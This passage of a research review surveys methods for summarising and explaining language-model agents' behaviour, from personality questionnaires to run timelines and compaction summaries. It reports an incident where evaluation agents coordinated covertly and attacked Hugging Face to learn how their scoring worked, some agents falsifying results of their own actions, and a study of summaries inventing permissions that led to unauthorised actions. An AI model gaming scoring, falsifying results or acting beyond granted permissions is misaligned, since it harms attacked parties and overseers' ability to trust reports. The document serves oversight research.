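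Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice in the list of scores, once with a release date in its name and once without. If both entries are the same model, their scores should be close. They differ by 0.3 to 0.7 on five factors, less than the gap of about 1.1 expected between two random models. But they differ by 3.0 on the absolutist factor, so a buyer should probably ignore that factor.

More planful models also succeeded more often (r = 0.38), and Zhao and colleagues conclude that planning directly helps. But newer models are more planful and generally more capable, so the correlation doesn't show that instructing an agent to plan more would improve its performance.

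### Self-descriptions and behaviour

Giving a model a personality questionnaire would take much less work than labelling thousands of runs. Zhao and colleagues compared their factors with models' answers to a questionnaire on the "Big Five" human traits, which include extraversion, conscientiousness and agreeableness. Extraversion should go with the energetic factor, but the correlation was only 0.07 (p = 0.58). The correlation was 0.12 between conscientiousness and the planful factor, and 0.20 in the wrong direction between agreeableness and the responsible factor. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

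Zhao and colleagues put the usual correlation for people at about 0.30. The p-values imply that the comparison covered about 65 models, so the true correlation between extraversion and "energetic" could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3. The two traits also correspond only loosely, since someone can be outgoing without writing "let me check" before opening a file.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) addresses the second problem by asking models about traits derived from the behaviour of language models. The average correlation between the models' answers and human ratings of their behaviour was still 0.09. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with ratings by other language models, so the behaviour was visible to observers. Self-description clearly matched behaviour only for verbosity. Together, the two studies indicate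 that a questionnaire is a poor substitute for watching the agent.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) examines why there is a gap between a model's questionnaire answers and its behaviour. Its experiment varies the questionnaire, whether the model answers it in the same conversation as the behavioural task, and how the researchers give the model a personality.

### Explanations of particular answers

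A model's account of one decision may be more useful than its answers about its personality. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar case, such as a patient of a different age, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

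gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10/30, or 33%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, which is good evidence that the explanations contain useful information.

However, little of that information seems to require self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain was still 88% to 95% as large, depending on the model family. Between 5% and 15% of self-explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

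People benefited much less in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, where 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61% to 63%, while their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. Some people changed a right answer because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts, which are closer to agents' usual work than yes-or-no questions about a short list of facts. For both models tested, ordinary self-explanations didn't help other models predict what would change the behaviour. After training to explain themselves, the models gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. These explanations helped weak predictors, but strong predictors did better with the transcript alone.

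## Accounts of a single long run by language-model agents

A profile describes what a model tends to do across many runs, so it can't explain why a particular run went wrong. Someone has to go through that run, which may contain millions of tokens written by dozens or hundreds of agents. Researchers have tried to make such runs readable with diagrams, timelines and written reports. Agents also summarise their runs for their own use.

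### Merging similar histories into a diagram

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) turns transcripts into a diagram of states and arrows. The method needs several runs of the same task. A language model reads the runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and the responses to them. The model then merges categories that mean the same thing and labels each step with an action and a response. The Alergia algorithm combines the labelled runs into a Markov chain, the type of diagram that abstract policy graphs also use.

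Suppose an agent answers customers' emails, and the language model reduces its steps to four events: search, ask, draft and send. Opening the refund policy and looking up a delivery date both count as "search", and any question to a colleague counts as "ask". Twenty runs follow three sequences:

| Sequence | Runs |
|---|---|
| search, draft, send | 9 |
| search, ask, draft, send | 3 |
| ask, draft, send | 8 |

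Alergia first arranges the runs in a tree, with a separate point for each history, so asking a colleague straight away and asking after a search are different points. The tree has nine points. The algorithm then merges points that have the same label and similar futures. Both "ask" points always lead to a draft and then to sending, so they become one state. The three "draft" points also merge, as do the three "send" points, which leaves four states. In the finished diagram, the agent begins with a search 60% of the time and asks a colleague after 25% of searches.

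Points with the same label stay separate if what follows them differs enough. For example, the agent might always send a draft it wrote straight after a search, but after asking the colleague and then writing a draft, it might often go back to them about it. Alergia could then keep two "draft" states. Abstract policy graphs can miss this difference.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tried the method on an agent that tests computers for security weaknesses. They ran the agent 20 times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable virtual machines, for up to 20 turns per run. For one machine, the diagram showed that once the agent had found what it needed, it finished the task immediately only 30% of the time, a frequency that a single transcript couldn't have shown.

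The researchers cut the diagrams for two other machines from 57 and 41 states to seven each. In the first, they kept only the shortest routes to success. In the second, they kept the most likely arrows from each state, removed states that couldn't lead to success, and merged states that formed loops. The two merged groups contain 2 and 11 states, so the small diagram covers only 18 of the original 41. One merged group contains a step that was important for success, which a reader of the small diagram could miss. Because both methods keep only routes to success, someone investigating a failure would have to cut the diagram differently.

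### One timeline for 13 million tokens

Long tasks are often too expensive to repeat 20 times. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source program that helps people review one run at a time. It numbers the main agent's outputs and lines up other information beside them. Some of this information comes directly from the record, such as messages from people, token use and the launch of sub-agents, which do part of the work for the main agent. Language models also label what the agent was doing, using categories that the analyst supplies. Reviewers can trace any label or event back to its place in the transcript.

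In the trial, an agent received a research question from an unpublished machine-learning paper and had to write a paper of its own. The main agent produced 580 outputs and launched sub-agents 79 times. Together, they generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of which came from the sub-agents. Reading it all at 250 words a minute would take about 650 hours.

In the timeline, the agent first spends a long period setting up tools and permissions. It then alternates between building tests and running them, and finally writes and reviews its paper. Writing and self-review account for about three quarters of the tokens, counting new input as well as output.

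Only two of the 580 outputs are labelled "hypothesising", compared with 56 for "reflecting" and 27 for "evidence interpretation". Pilditch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have formed few hypotheses, but they also note that each output gets only one label, which could hide hypotheses that were secondary in an output. The labels also cover only the main agent's outputs, so ideas that first appeared in the sub-agents' work wouldn't count.

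To check the labels, Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify each output five times, and all five answers agreed for 82% of outputs. As with the Act-ONOMY labels, this shows that the labels are fairly stable, not that they are correct. There were no human labels for comparison, and the agent was also Claude Opus 4.7.

### How the analyst's choices affect the findings

Pilditch and colleagues worry that language models give analysts too much freedom. An analyst chooses the model that does the labelling, the categories, the unit to label and the statistics. Each choice may be reasonable, but a different set of choices could lead to a different finding. In their trial, for example, a single category for hypothesising and reflecting would have covered 58 outputs, or 10% of the total, so the striking lack of hypotheses would have disappeared.

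They recommend fixing the categories before analysing the runs to be compared, and keeping the transcripts used to develop the categories separate from those used to test them. Transect also stores the labelling instructions and answers so that others can inspect them. Another check replaces the category names with neutral codes to see whether the labels change. But Transect doesn't force analysts to keep the transcripts separate, and its defaults can affect what people see. For example, if an analyst doesn't specify which attempt at a task to examine, Transect picks the earliest successful one.

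Links to the transcript help with only some of these problems. A reviewer can read the two outputs labelled "hypothesising" and decide whether the label fits, but would have to look at the remaining 578 to find out whether the program missed others. If a random sample of 60 of these contained no hypotheses, up to about 5% of the 578, or 29 outputs, could still contain one. A claim in a summary that an agent rarely or never did something should therefore come with a sample of the outputs without the label.

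Transect found 922 cases in which one agent session read a file that another had written. These cases suggest where agents shared work, but don't show that the session that read the file used its contents. The purpose of 558 of them remained unclear.

### From 70,000 messages to a motive

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation found a way to communicate with one another, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating what the agents had been trying to do. Their August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes over 70,000 messages and files from about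 1,200 agents. The researchers also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

They reduced this material in several steps:

1. They reassembled files that the agents had split into fragments. This turned 1.2 million entries into just over 70,000 messages and files.
2. They used the transcripts to work out which agents had written and read each message, and roughly when.
3. Language models sorted the messages by project and searched the transcripts for particular behaviours, such as attempts to avoid detection.
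4. To study motives, a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. It tagged every reason it found in their reasoning.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
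| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The language model also chose a main motive for each agent, which was understanding the scoring program for about 60% of them and finding solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for another way to get the scoring program to pass their work.

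The ranking of these two motives is less certain than it looks from the numbers. Almost as many agents mentioned solutions or records as mentioned the scoring program, so the ranking depends on how the language model chose between the two motives. Wijk and colleagues say that the motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the tags carefully. The sample also came from a single hour, and agents that started the attack may have had different reasons from those that joined later. The evidence is stronger for the broader claim that most agents wanted something they thought would help them or others pass their tasks.

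### How complete and reliable was the evidence?

The investigators were fairly confident that they had most of the relevant records. They searched the transcripts for 100 random messages and found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases, and the agent that probably wrote it in six more. They therefore estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of activity on the message board. Earlier, when they had only about 285 transcripts, a similar test had shown that most of the relevant activity was missing, and OpenAI later provided a much larger set.

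They were less confident in the analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of its own, too much for three people to check. One early figure left out a large amount of data, and another analysis reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its account did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.

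GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the agents in the attack, and ran about 5% of them. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but couldn't rule that out. They say they understand this incident less well than simpler ones that people can investigate by hand, but that nobody could have covered this much material in the time without AI.

Even a link to the original transcript wouldn't settle every question, because in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some results of their own actions. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot. Readers outside OpenAI can check even less, because the company allowed the public report to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word.

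### Summaries that agents write for their successors

The agents in a long run also depend on summaries. When the record becomes too long, the model writes a summary, the system drops most of the earlier history, and the model continues from the summary. This is called *compaction*, and it happened eight times in Transect's trial. Afterward, the agent may have no way to check the summary against what happened.

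In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) checked whether such summaries state rules or permissions that the record contradicts. Two small models worked on record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks, each with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. At compaction, the model wrote a summary for its successor, which didn't see the user's original request. A program flagged suspicious sentences, and two AI readers checked the flagged summaries against the ledger and the history. The table counts only summaries that both readers judged wrong.

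| Model | Summaries | False restriction | False permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 13 (1.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 26 (2.4%) | 14 (1.3%) |

The true rates are probably higher, because nobody read the summaries that the program didn't flag. The AI readers may also have been too strict. When Chu reread 60 cases from an earlier set, he confirmed six of the seven that the AI readers had confirmed, plus 12 that they had not.

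Rates this low can still matter in a long run. If each compaction independently had a 1.3% chance of adding a false permission, a run with eight compactions would have about a 10% chance of adding at least one. The actual risk will depend on the model and the task.

In one summary, the agent reported that someone had approved a change, although that person had since withdrawn the approval. To measure the effect of such errors, Chu reran the successor from the moment of compaction with neutral text in place of the false sentences. Replacing false permissions reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Unauthorised actions fell less in a later set, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. Chu chose the first comparison after seeing the data. Replacing false restrictions had no significant effect on how often the successor asked for confirmation in the planned test (p = 0.58).

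Adding the correct permissions to the end of the summary helped, but didn't fully cancel the effect of a false approval Chu had planted. Removing the false sentence is therefore safer than adding a correction. A program could do this by requiring each permission in a summary to cite the entry that granted it, then checking that the entry exists and that nobody has withdrawn the permission.

Changing the original instructions also reduced false restrictions. The instructions had said only that some actions need approval. When Chu replaced this with a sentence explaining where approval requirements come from, the share of summaries with false restrictions on new tasks fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. The models still asked for approval about as often as before when the ledger required it.

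### Do these accounts help readers?

None of these studies tested whether people understood or predicted agents better. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues plan to run user studies of their diagrams. Pilditch and colleagues didn't measure whether Transect saved reviewers time or improved their decisions. Wijk and colleagues checked parts of their evidence, but not what readers learned from their report.

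Some evidence comes from readers that are themselves language models. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used their diagrams to guide a smaller model through the same security tests. The smaller model succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts without help, 7 of 60 with a short written strategy, and 23 of 60 when a program followed the diagram and suggested one step at a time. The diagrams therefore contain useful information about the tasks. But the program also prevented repetition and detected dead ends, so the diagram may not account for all of the improvement. The experiment also measured success at the tasks, which is different from predicting what the original agent would do.

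Chu's experiment comes closest to measuring how a summary affects its reader, since it changed particular sentences and recorded what the successor did next. But it mainly shows the harm false sentences can do, and a person might read the same summary more sceptically.

A prediction test for people could use a run that has already finished. One group of reviewers would get an account of the first 400 of its 580 outputs, as a diagram, a timeline or a page of prose, and another group would spend the same amount of time with the raw transcript. Both groups would then predict what the agent did at several later points, including some where it changed course. They should also answer questions about things that never happened, because each account leaves out most of the run.
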